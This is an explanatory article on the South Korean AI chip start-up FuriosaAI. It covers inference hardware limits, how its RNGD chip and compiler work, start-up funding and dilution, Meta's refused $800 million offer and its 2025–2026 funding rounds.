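# FuriosaAI's 2026 funding round and its planned IPO

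## Chips for running AI models, and how their makers raise money

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI, a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models, was looking for investors ahead of a stock market listing. The company wanted $300 million to $500 million, largely to mass-produce its second chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"). The round closed in October at $620 million and valued the company at about $2.9 billion (Dina, *FuriosaAI Series D*, 2026).

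### Training and inference

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. To train the model, its developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights a little each time so that its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to calculate a reply to a request. The cost of inference grows with every user, even after training has ended. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this cost determines whether AI is profitable, and they cite projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over the next five to eight years.

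Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator is a chip, or a card carrying one, that speeds up this arithmetic. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do thousands of similar calculations at once. NPU, or neural processing unit, is the usual term in Korea for an accelerator designed only for AI. FuriosaAI makes NPUs for inference.

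The case for a separate inference chip rests on how a language model produces text. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second phase, called decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The chip must fetch the weights again for every new token, and when it serves a single request, it uses each weight only once per fetch (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

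They make the point exact with the roofline model, a standard formula for the most work a chip can do per second:

speed ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (bytes it can read per second) and I is the number of operations the program does per byte read. In decode, each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so I is about 1. A current data-centre GPU can do a few hundred operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so most of its arithmetic circuits are idle during decode, and faster ones would not help. Prefill needs only roughly a hundredth as many bytes per operation as decode for the Qwen3 model, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

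The weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, reads at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read those weights about 209 times a second. This limits it to about 209 tokens per second for one user, however fast it multiplies.

The figure of 209 tokens per second is only a ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives timings for models of about this size on four Nvidia GPUs, handling one request at a time. The L4 reached roughly 81% of its peak bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak, which would reduce the 209 tokens per second to about 56. Peak bandwidth therefore predicts the slower L4's speed fairly well but overstates the H100's by a factor of more than three, so measured tokens per second are a better guide than the bandwidth on a specification sheet.

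Operators also usually process requests from several users together, which is called batching. If 50 requests run together, one pass through the weights yields 50 tokens, and the arithmetic circuits have more to do. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far, and the chip has to reread it at every step. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for the same Llama model takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, which is larger than the model itself. Batching therefore helps a great deal with short chats but much less with long documents.

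This is why nearly every data-centre accelerator carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, one stack of the newest type delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, while an ordinary server memory module delivers 51. Cerebras and Groq, two American start-ups, tried to do without HBM by keeping everything in memory on the processor itself, but language models outgrew that space and both later had to add external memory. HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by about 35% from 2023 to 2025, while that of an older standard type of memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 HBM was in short supply.

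Power is the other limit, because a data centre's wiring and cooling fix how many kilowatts each rack of servers may draw. An operator who has reached that figure cannot add another card, even with money and floor space to spare. A rack with 14 kilowatts for accelerators could run 20 H100s, which Epoch AI lists at 700 watts each, or 77 RNGD cards, which draw 180 watts each. An H100 may do several times the work of a smaller card, so the operator needs to compare performance per watt, which is tokens per second divided by the power drawn.

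A specialised chip could in theory compete here, because moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation (the figures come from an old manufacturing process, so only the rough ratio matters). *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that during decode, extra power yields more tokens if it goes into reading memory faster than if it goes into calculating faster. It also calls the GPU optimal for training and prefill, so a specialised chip could compete for only part of the work.

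### Nvidia's position

Nvidia, the company that every accelerator start-up has to take customers from, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much as FuriosaAI's $620 million in about half a day.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary with what they measure. Nvidia had about 90% of the accelerator market in August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Patel and Singh cite a projection of 70–75% through the rest of the decade. Epoch AI, which measures computing capacity instead of money, put Nvidia at just over 60% in estimates from January 2026, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Part of the gap is probably due to price, because Google and Amazon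 design chips largely for their own data centres and do not charge themselves Nvidia's margins.

Nvidia's margins attract competitors. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so about $75 of every $100 in sales remained after the direct cost of the goods, and a high-end chip sells for around $30,000. Jon Peddie Research counted 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026), which identifies inference as the stage where a wider range of processors has a chance to compete. Competition has not hurt Nvidia much so far. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, June 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training deeper into inference.

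Software is a good part of why customers stay with Nvidia. The company has spent nearly two decades on CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, and on libraries of routines that its engineers have tuned by hand for each generation of chip. If a bank runs a chatbot on Nvidia cards and wants to switch to another make, its engineers have to get the model through the new chip's compiler, the program that turns a description of the model into instructions for that chip. They also have to replace any routines written specially for CUDA, check that the answers are still correct and fast enough, and do much of this again when the bank changes models. If the new supplier then goes out of business, the bank owns hardware that nobody maintains. A card that is 20% cheaper to run may not justify this work and risk.

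Researchers unintentionally add to Nvidia's advantage. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia's chips will make up about 91% of accelerator mentions in AI papers in 2026. This measures research habits, not sales, but it suggests that the code for a new method usually works on Nvidia's chips first, and other chipmakers then have to support it.

The lock-in is weaker for inference than for training. A laboratory that trains models needs chips that can run the new ideas it tries every week. A company that only serves customers may need just three or four well-known models to work, which a small chip maker can manage. Start-ups saw this early. Fortune (2024) described Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Etched as pursuing inference, and quoted an analyst who said most spending on computing power still went to training.

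### What a chip company pays for before it sells anything

FuriosaAI is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes them. A fabless start-up avoids the many billions of dollars that a modern chip factory costs, but it still has many bills to pay before its first sale.

A company developing an AI chip usually spends the first two or three years designing it. During this time, its money goes on engineers' salaries, licences for design software and ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. The company then sends the finished design to the foundry, which makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer. A set for an advanced process costs many millions of dollars. The first test chips come back some months later. If they contain a serious fault, the company pays for new masks and waits again.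 Meanwhile, it has to write the software and lend or give sample cards to possible customers, who may test them for months before ordering any.

All of this is expensive, but it costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred cards or a hundred thousand. Production costs rise with volume, because each card needs part of a wafer, stacks of HBM and a place on the packaging line where a contractor joins the two. When supply is tight, suppliers often want a commitment or a deposit long before delivery.

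A hypothetical company has spent $100 million on design, masks and test chips. Its card costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000. In January it orders 20,000 cards and pays the $100 million up front. Customers will pay $200 million for them, but only the following January, after manufacture, delivery and testing. Demand looks good, so in July the company orders 40,000 more for another $200 million. It has now paid $300 million for production, three times what the chip cost to develop, and has received nothing from customers. Real suppliers seldom ask for the full price on the day of the order, so the actual shortfall would be smaller but follow the same pattern. The shortfall is largest when business is going well, because the company has to place each larger order before customers have paid for the last one.

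Nvidia has the same costs on a much larger scale. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia has therefore promised suppliers more than three times its revenue for the quarter, ahead of sales. But it made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the same quarter and can pay suppliers out of its earnings. A start-up with few sales cannot, and banks are wary of lending against chips that a newer model may make obsolete within a couple of years, so it has to raise money by selling shares.

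### Funding rounds, valuation and dilution

A private company raises money in rounds, each time creating new shares and selling them to investors at an agreed price. The first is usually called the seed round and later ones are lettered from A, so a Series D is the fourth lettered round. By then the company has normally shown that its product works, and investors are betting on how many it can sell.

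Suppose the invented chip company has 90 million shares and needs its $300 million. It and the investors agree that the business is worth $900 million before the investment. This pre-money valuation sets the price at $10 a share, so the company issues 30 million new shares to raise the $300 million. Adding the new cash to the $900 million gives a post-money valuation of $1.2 billion. The new investors' stake is always the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation, here 300 / 1,200, or 25%.

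A founder with 18 million shares owned 20% of the company before the round and owns 15% after it, a reduction called dilution. At $10 each, the shares are worth $180 million both before and after the deal, but they now carry a smaller portion of the vote and of any future profit. Dilution is greater when the valuation is lower. If investors had valued the business at only $300 million before the round, the same cash would have bought them half the company and left the founder with 10%. This is why founders negotiate over the pre-money valuation, and why it helps to have working chips and signed customers before seeking the largest sum.

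Headlines tend to give the post-money figure because it is larger. FuriosaAI's $2.9 billion valuation is a post-money figure. 전 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조*, gives the same amount in won, about 3.8 trillion, as the company's value after the investment. A post-money figure is also less certain than it looks, because it applies the price that a few investors paid for the newest shares to every share, although the newest shares often carry extra rights, such as getting their holders' money back first if the company is sold at a low price.

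An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. If the invented company sells another 30 million new shares in an IPO at $15 each, it raises $450 million and has 150 million shares worth $2.25 billion. The founder's stake falls to 12%, worth $270 million. The Series D investors now hold 20%, worth $450 million against the $300 million they paid. Once any agreed waiting period ends, they can sell on the exchange, which is hard to do with shares in a private company. At an IPO price of $8, their stake would be worth $240 million, a $60 million loss. The return for investors in the last private round therefore depends mainly on the IPO price.

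## 2017 to 2024: the company and how its RNGD chip works

June Paik, who had designed chips at AMD and Samsung Electronics, founded FuriosaAI in Seoul in April 2017 with two partners. An early company slide deck lists them as Hanjoon Kim, a Samsung chip architect who became chief technology officer, and Koo Hyung-il, a professor at Ajou University who worked on neural-network algorithms. According to TechSpot, which retells a Wall Street Journal profile, Paik had torn an Achilles tendon at a company football match and spent months in bed watching Stanford's online courses on AI. He named the company after the heroine of *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

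The seed round raised 1.3 billion won, roughly $1 million, and the first investor was the start-up fund of NAVER, the Korean search company. That was far too little to make a chip. FuriosaAI first ran its design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and in 2019 it was the only Asian start-up to submit results to MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests for AI hardware. Paik took out loans, and the company delayed its executives' salaries for months in 2019 to avoid raising money at a lower valuation. A Series A that October raised 8 billion won, and a Series B in 2021 raised 80 billion.

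FuriosaAI's first chip, Warboy, runs vision models, which sort images into categories or find objects in video. In September 2021, the company announced that Warboy was about 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's T4, a 2018 card, in the MLPerf tests for those two tasks, and that the T4 cost 2.5 to 3 times as much (Seon, 2021, *Korean startup FuriosaAI's Warboy overtakes Nvidia*). FuriosaAI had entered Warboy in the tests' preview category, which is for hardware not yet on sale.

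Mass production at Samsung began only in the first quarter of 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *FuriosaAI Embarks on Semiconductor Development for ChatGPT Service* named Kakao Enterprise, a Korean cloud provider, as a user. It also reported that half the companies in a government AI voucher programme had chosen Warboy, and that about 60 of the 100 companies in a state computing programme worked with FuriosaAI and Kakao Enterprise. These are counts of companies, most of them in state-supported programmes, so they are weak evidence of how many cards FuriosaAI sold or what customers would have paid without the support.

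Warboy reads its memory at 66 gigabytes per second, which would limit an 8-gigabyte language model to about eight tokens per second for one user. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, led FuriosaAI to design a different chip, RNGD. Paik (2024) said in *RNGD*, his Hot Chips conference talk, that the company had the idea in 2021, began development in 2022, had the first chips in May 2024 and gave the first language-model demonstration that July. In June 2021 he had expected to launch a next-generation chip in the second half of 2022, so if he meant RNGD, it was nearly two years late.

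### Tensor contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one, a table has two and a stack of tables has three. Tensor contraction multiplies two tensors and sums over the dimensions they share. In matrix multiplication, the best-known case, the shared dimension is k:

C[m][n] = sum over k of A[m][k] × B[k][n]

Language models usually need more dimensions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *TCP*, the company's architecture paper, give the example of a feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that processes each token separately:

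out[b][l][f] = sum over e of in[b][l][e] × w[e][f]

Here b is the request within the batch, l is the token's position in the text, e indexes the numbers that describe the token going in, f indexes the numbers coming out, and w holds the weights. Suppose two numbers, (4, 5), describe a token, and the weights are 2 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 3 in the second. The first output is 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 8 and the second is 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 19. With the same weights, a token from another user's request, (1, 2), becomes (2, 7). The sum runs only over e, so each output keeps the b and l of its input.

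On most accelerators, the basic operation multiplies two matrices of a fixed size. No single instruction computes the whole formula, so the software must first cut each contraction into pieces of that size. Google's TPU, for example, has used a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. If a model needs a 130 by 130 block of results, the software has to cover it with four 128 by 128 blocks and fill the rest with zeros, so only 26% of the work is useful.

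Smaller blocks waste less computation on zeros but reuse less data. To calculate a 4 by 4 block of results, a chip reads four rows of one matrix and four columns of the other, and uses each number four times. In a 64 by 64 block it uses each number 64 times, so it reads one-sixteenth as much for each multiplication. A designer who fixes the block size must accept one of these losses, and inference makes the choice harder because batch sizes and text lengths change from moment to moment. The software may also have to rearrange data between operations when one produces results in a different order than the next one needs.

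Nvidia's libraries reduce these losses by combining small blocks into larger ones in on-chip memory, using routines tuned for many shapes. FuriosaAI's approach therefore has the largest potential advantage on models that those libraries suit poorly.

### Slices, and reuse of data on the chip

FuriosaAI's chip architecture, the Tensor Contraction Processor (TCP), uses the whole contraction as its basic operation. RNGD has eight processing elements, each with a small conventional processor for control, an engine that moves data to and from memory, and 64 compute slices. Each slice has half a megabyte of its own memory and separate circuits to fetch numbers from it, multiply and add them, and write the results back. Each processing element also has a 65th slice as a spare, so one manufacturing fault doesn't necessarily ruin a large and expensive chip.

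A slice contains eight dot-product engines. In every clock cycle, each engine multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the results. The whole chip can therefore do 8 × 64 × 8 × 64 = 262,144 multiplications per cycle. At a billion cycles per second, counting multiplications and additions separately, that is about 524 trillion operations per second, which FuriosaAI lists as 512 trillion.

Those engines are useful only if numbers reach them fast enough. Kim and colleagues show how the chip supplies them during attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. In their example, each of 256 tokens has a query and a key, both lists of 128 numbers, and the chip must multiply every query by every key. Sixteen slices share the work, and each holds 16 keys. The chip reads a query from one slice's memory and sends it to all eight engines there, which compare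 it with eight keys and then with the other eight. A network passes the query to the next slice, which does the same with its own keys. After all 16 slices, the chip has used the query 256 times and read it from memory once.

The network between slices can also change how they divide a calculation. *FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of joining four slices. With 8-bit numbers, the network can send the same 64 inputs to all four, which then produce 32 results at once. This suits calculations where many results depend on the same input. For a long sum, it can instead pair the slices so that each pair covers 128 inputs and produces eight results. Both arrangements do 2,048 multiplications per cycle, so the software can choose the one that leaves fewer engines idle.

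Up to four processing elements can work as one. According to FuriosaAI's developer documentation, an operator can also divide a card into two, four or eight separate NPUs, each with its own share of memory bandwidth, and give them to different customers. This is useful for models too small to use a card's full capacity.

### A schedule fixed in advance

On a GPU, the hardware assigns much of the work while the program runs, and caches determine which data stay close to the arithmetic circuits. FuriosaAI's compiler makes nearly all of these decisions before the model serves any requests. It plans where each piece of a tensor is stored, which slices work on it and in what order.

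In Choi and colleagues' simplest example, a chip with four compute units multiplies two matrices. The compiler rewrites the calculation as nested loops. The outermost loop divides the columns of the result among the four units, which run in parallel. The middle loops set the order in which each unit works through its share, which determines how long a number stays in a nearby buffer for reuse. The dot-product engines carry out the innermost loops in one cycle. A different loop order gives the same answer but may take more time or energy.

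FuriosaAI calls a particular loop order a tactic. Because the hardware runs each tactic the same way every time, the compiler can estimate its duration and power use without running it, and so can compare many tactics. Kim and colleagues did this for one attention layer, using estimates from chip-design software rather than measurements on a card, and found large differences. Tactics that used all eight dot-product engines in a slice drew less power than others that took equally long.

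The best tactic for one operation may be a poor choice for the model as a whole. If a layer leaves its results spread across the slices in a way that does not suit the next layer, the compiler has to add a step to rearrange them. It therefore uses rules of thumb and mathematical optimisation to search for a combination of tactics that works well across all the layers. Language models make this search easier because they repeat nearly the same block of layers dozens of times.

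The schedule also covers reading from HBM. While the slices calculate one layer, the data-moving engine fetches the weights for the next. With a long prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so the reading adds almost no time. During decode, the reading takes longer and the slices wait. Text lengths and batch sizes can still change at run time because the control processor can set these dimensions without recompiling the model.

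### From PyTorch to the chip

FuriosaAI's software takes a model written in PyTorch, the free programming library most developers use, and records it as a graph of operations. A tool called the quantizer then converts the weights to 8-bit numbers or, in some formats, 4-bit ones, so the card has less data to read from memory. If the model needs several cards, a second tool divides it among them. The compiler turns each part into commands for the chip, and a runtime program loads these onto the cards and runs them.

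A company that serves a model to many users also needs software to queue requests and form batches. The usual choice on GPUs is vLLM, an open-source program. FuriosaAI offers a replacement, Furiosa-LLM, which it describes as compatible with vLLM and with the format that applications use to send requests to OpenAI's models. In the simplest case, a bank could move its chatbot to RNGD by sending the chatbot's requests to a new server, without changing the chatbot's own code. Furiosa-LLM adds a waiting request to the batch as soon as another finishes, so one long reply does not hold up the rest. It also stores each conversation's key-value cache in small blocks, so it does not have to reserve memory for the longest possible conversation.

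Programmers who want more control can use TCL, FuriosaAI's language for writing individual operations, or a lower-level interface called vISA. A sample program in FuriosaAI's *Tensor Contraction Processor, architected in the shape of AI* multiplies 4-bit floating-point weights. It looks up each weight in a table of 16 values and converts it to a 16-bit number before multiplying. The 4-bit weights take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones, but the multiplication runs at RNGD's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed.

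### The specifications and the speed limit

The change from vision to language is visible in FuriosaAI's specifications for its two chips:

| | Warboy | RNGD |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Samsung 14 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Memory | 16 GB LPDDR4X (up to 32 GB) | 48 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 66 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 32 MB | 256 MB |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 64 trillion | 512 trillion |
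| Power | 40–60 W | 180 W |

RNGD's peak arithmetic speed is eight times Warboy's, and its memory bandwidth is almost 23 times as high. The higher bandwidth required high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In FuriosaAI's *Implementing HBM3 in RNGD*, the company's head of hardware, Sang Min Lee, called HBM3 a major reason for working with the manufacturer TSMC and the Taiwanese chip-design company GUC, because both had experience with it. TSMC's 5-nanometre process packs transistors much more tightly than the process used for Warboy, and RNGD has about 40 billion transistors, compared with Warboy's 5 billion.

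The 256 megabytes of on-chip memory are far faster than HBM but can hold only about 3% of an 8-gigabyte model. They store the data the chip is currently using, such as the next few weights and intermediate results, and everything else has to come from HBM.

FuriosaAI has published two power figures for RNGD, 150 watts in the 2024 paper and 180 watts on its product page, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*. Choi and colleagues measured 181 watts in total while running a language model, of which the chip drew 159, so the lower figure probably refers to the chip and the higher one to the card. A data centre has to power the whole card, and calculating performance per watt with 150 watts instead of 180 makes it look 20% better. The card can also draw more than 180 watts. In *Mismatch of known TDP and results from furiosa-smi in RNGD*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reported benchmark runs that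 averaged above that figure. FuriosaAI replied that readings consistently above 180 watts would be unusual.

For a language model, the most important line in the table is bandwidth. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the card has to read nearly all of it:

1,500 GB/s ÷ 8 GB = 187.5 tokens per second

One card serving one user can therefore generate at most about 190 tokens per second with this model, unless it uses smaller weights or a technique that produces several tokens per pass. An H100's limit is about 419 tokens per second, double its limit with 16-bit weights.

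Batching raises the card's total output. If W is the size of the weights, C the size of one conversation's cache, N the number of users and B the bandwidth, then:

total tokens per second ≤ N × B ÷ (W + N × C)

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 4,000 tokens in each conversation, C is about half a gigabyte. The limits are then as follows:

| Users at once | Read for each step | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
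|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 GB | 176 | 176 |
| 16 | 16 GB | 1,500 | 94 |
| 64 | 40 GB | 2,400 | 38 |

The total rises more than eightfold from one user to 16, but only 60% from 16 to 64, because most of the reading by then is for the caches. At about 80 users, the card's 48 gigabytes are full. With 128,000 tokens in each conversation, one cache takes 17.2 gigabytes, so the card can hold only two users, with a combined limit of about 71 tokens per second.

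FuriosaAI's own figures follow the same pattern. Kim and colleagues give 935 tokens per second for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a batch of 16, and 1,293 with a batch of 32, so doubling the number of users raised output by 38%. (RNGD's first language-model demonstration came in July 2024, about when the paper appeared, so these figures may come from the company's performance model.) On an actual card, Choi and colleagues measured 3,265 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B. The card reached 17 times the limit for one user because the test supplied all the requests at once, which let it process them in large batches. The test measured the card's total output, not how quickly one person gets an answer.

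Each token of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, so RNGD's arithmetic circuits could in theory produce 32,000 tokens per second. With 64 users, memory limits the total to 2,400 tokens per second, which leaves those circuits idle more than 90% of the time. The TCP design's use of a query 256 times saves energy and speeds up prefill, when there is enough arithmetic to keep the slices busy, but it does not read the weights from HBM any faster during decode.

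RNGD's claim to efficiency in decode rests on its high memory bandwidth relative to its power. It can read 8.3 gigabytes per second for each watt, against 4.8 for an H100, using the official power figures for both. Kim and colleagues attribute RNGD's throughput per watt to this ratio. The tests against Nvidia's cards will show how much of the advantage remains in practice.

### What the design costs

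A bad schedule wastes the hardware, and RNGD can do little to correct one while it runs, so the quality of the compiler matters a great deal. Compiler changes alone raised Warboy's speed by 113% in six months, according to FuriosaAI (2024). The company presents this as a benefit because customers get a faster card without buying a new one, but it also means that early customers were getting less than half the speed their hardware could deliver. FuriosaAI has about 200 people and has to keep improving the compiler for every kind of model its customers want.

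New models are the hardest case. FuriosaAI promises on its website that they run well without hand-written code, which is plausible for a model that combines familiar operations in new sizes. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, and say they offer low-level access partly because the compiler may not produce good enough code for a completely new operation. They add that academic researchers have regularly beaten the GPU makers' own software, and the makers then adopted the improvements. Nvidia gets much of this help for free, while FuriosaAI would have to attract such researchers or do the work itself.

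The design still requires padding for some models. Slices work best when a tensor's dimensions are powers of two and its last dimension matches the width of the dot-product engines. The inner dimension of Llama 2's feed-forward layers is not a power of two, so the software pads it with zeros and some of the hardware does useless work. RNGD also cannot save time by skipping individual weights that are zero, a technique called fine-grained sparsity. Kim and colleagues left it out because the circuits take up space and use power, and because storing weights in fewer bits has worked better for language models. If developers came to prefer models with many zero weights, the company would need a new chip.

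Memory capacity is a more immediate limit. At one byte per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model leaves 16 of the card's 48 gigabytes for caches, but at two bytes it needs 64 gigabytes and does not fit. A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit at one byte per parameter. At half a byte it takes up 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it can hold the one-byte version, which takes up 70, but with little space left for users' conversations. Capacity matters even more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, because the card reads less per token but still has to store the whole model.

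For larger models, FuriosaAI sells a server with eight cards. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* lists 384 gigabytes of memory, a combined bandwidth of 12,000 gigabytes per second and a power draw of 3 kilowatts. The server draws more than twice the 1,440 watts of its eight cards because it also has to power processors, fans and ordinary memory. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is slightly too big for the cards' memory at one byte per parameter, and a model with a trillion parameters would not fit even at half a byte per parameter.

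Cards that split a model also have to exchange intermediate results, over a connection that carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 4% of the speed of HBM. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, and two cards running it exchange 8,192 numbers per token twice in each layer. At two bytes per number, each card sends 2.6 megabytes per token, which takes about 40 microseconds. Reading the weights takes 23 milliseconds, so the amount of data sent hardly matters during decode, although the small delays of 160 separate exchanges add up. For a 4,000-token prompt, each card has to send more than 10 gigabytes, which takes about 0.16 seconds, while the arithmetic takes at least 0.55 seconds. Unless the compiler can overlap the transfer with the arithmetic, the user waits up to 30% longer for the first word of the reply.

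## 2025 to January 2026: a refused offer from Meta and a plan to raise up to $500 million

At the start of 2025, FuriosaAI had a working RNGD chip but no major customer for it and too little money to order it in large numbers. Meta offered to buy the company for about $800 million. FuriosaAI turned the offer down in March and raised $125 million in July, mainly from Korean institutions. By January 2026 it was planning to raise up to $500 million more.

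### Meta's offer

Meta was one of several large technology companies designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. TechRadar's *South Korea's hottest AI hardware startup reportedly said no to $800m acquisition* quotes an insider who spoke to Maeil Business Newspaper, a Korean financial daily. The insider said Meta had been looking at AI chip companies in the United States and Israel since October 2024, then settled on FuriosaAI and opened negotiations at the beginning of 2025.

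FuriosaAI publicly discussed a possible sale during the negotiations. On 18 February its executive director, Jeong Young-beom, told a forum at the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, that the company would rather take investment than sell, but could not find the amount it wanted in Korea. He said it was still considering all its options. Asia Business Daily's *'Meta Sale Rumors' FuriosaAI CEO* reported that on 5 March Paik asked the government, at a parliamentary committee, for large projects and test sites that would create demand for Korean AI chips.

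On 24 March Paik told his employees and Meta that the company would not continue the talks, according to industry sources who spoke to The Korea Times (2025). Bloomberg attributed the news to one anonymous person with knowledge of the matter. OODA Loop's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta's $800 Million Offer* reports that FuriosaAI declined to comment and that Bloomberg could not immediately reach Meta.

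Meta's $800 million offer was worth about 1.2 trillion won. Asia Business Daily's *"Rejected Meta's Proposal"... PuriosaAI Begins Development of Independent Chip* put FuriosaAI's value at around 800 billion won, so the offer was roughly 50% above that estimate. DSC Investment, a Korean venture capital firm and early investor, held more than 10% of the shares and would have received at least $80 million if Meta had paid every shareholder the same price.

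Jeong's remarks establish that FuriosaAI was considering a sale. The price, and everything about how the talks ended, comes from anonymous sources. Dozens of articles repeat the story, but most rely on Maeil's insider or Bloomberg's single source, and these could be the same person.

### The reported reasons for refusing

Maeil's insider said the talks failed because the two sides disagreed about the direction of the business and its organisation after the takeover, not because of the price. Capital Brief's *FuriosaAI turns down US$800m bid from Meta*, also drawing on Maeil, adds that there was some debate inside FuriosaAI over the price, while Paik was unhappy with other terms. Both accounts could be true if some of Paik's colleagues wanted more money but he would have refused even a higher offer. It is not known what kind of organisation either side wanted.

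Meta and FuriosaAI disagreed over the company's direction. If Meta had bought it, FuriosaAI's staff would have had to design chips only for Meta's own AI services, according to Entrepreneur. That would have been easier in some ways, because the compiler would have had to handle only Meta's models and FuriosaAI would not have had to persuade customers such as banks to leave Nvidia. But it would have ended RNGD as a product for other companies, just as the first large ones were trying it out.

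Those trials may have been another reason. Asia Business Daily reported that good results from recent evaluations had persuaded the company that it would gain more from making its own chips. LG AI Research, the AI lab of the Korean electronics group LG, was testing RNGD at the time, and so was Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. LG approved the chip that July after seven months of evaluation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Challenger FuriosaAI Scores First Major Customer LG* (2025), so the evaluation must have started around December 2024 and was about half finished when Paik ended the talks. He could have seen encouraging results by then, though he did not yet have the LG contract.

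FuriosaAI also expected to receive about 70 billion won (some $48 million) within a month. This included 30 billion won for which the state-run Korea Development Bank had signed a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. The total was about 6% of what Meta had offered. It could pay FuriosaAI's roughly 140 employees at the time for a good while, but could hardly fund a large production run as well.

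All these explanations put FuriosaAI in a good light while it was asking other investors for money. A company that refuses an offer because its chip did well in tests is more attractive to them than one that held out for a higher price. The account may still be true, and LG's later decision supports the part about the tests, but nobody from Meta has given its side in these reports.

### The bridge round of July 2025

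A bridge round brings in extra money between two lettered rounds, usually to carry a company to the next and larger one. On 31 July 2025 FuriosaAI announced that it had raised 170 billion won, or $125 million, in a bridge round that followed its Series C. Asia Business Daily's *FuriosaAI Raises 170 Billion Won in Series C Bridge* counted about 40 participating institutions and listed what the main ones paid:

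| Investor | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Korea Development Bank | 30 |
| Keistone Partners | 20 |
| PI Partners | 13.2 |
| Eugene-Growth Finance Fund | 11.6 |
| Industrial Bank of Korea | 10 |
| IBK Securities | 6 |
| IBK Venture Investment | 5 |
| Daesung Startup Investment | 5 |
| Kakao Investment | 3 |
| About 30 others | about 66 |

The Korea Development Bank invested exactly the 30 billion won in its letter of intent, so this was probably the round FuriosaAI had expected to finish in April. If so, it took about three months longer than expected and raised more than twice as much. Two state banks, the Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea, supplied 30% of the money together with two affiliates of the latter. Private equity funds, which rarely invest in companies this young, put in 40 billion won. The average investment was about $3 million, and raising $500 million at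 that average would take more than 160 investors.

FuriosaAI said it was valued at $735 million and had raised a total of $246 million since 2017. The bridge round therefore brought in slightly more than all the earlier rounds combined. The seed round, Series A and Series B had raised about 89 billion won, which leaves roughly 80 billion for the original Series C.

Korean media called FuriosaAI a unicorn after this round. The word usually means a private company worth at least $1 billion, but in Korea the threshold is often 1 trillion won. FuriosaAI had just reached that value, as investors put in 170 billion won at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won, which gave the new shareholders 17% of the company.

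The $735 million valuation included the $125 million FuriosaAI had just raised. Excluding that money, the bridge investors valued the company at about $610 million, almost a quarter less than the $800 million Meta had offered before the round. In won, the gap was about 30%.

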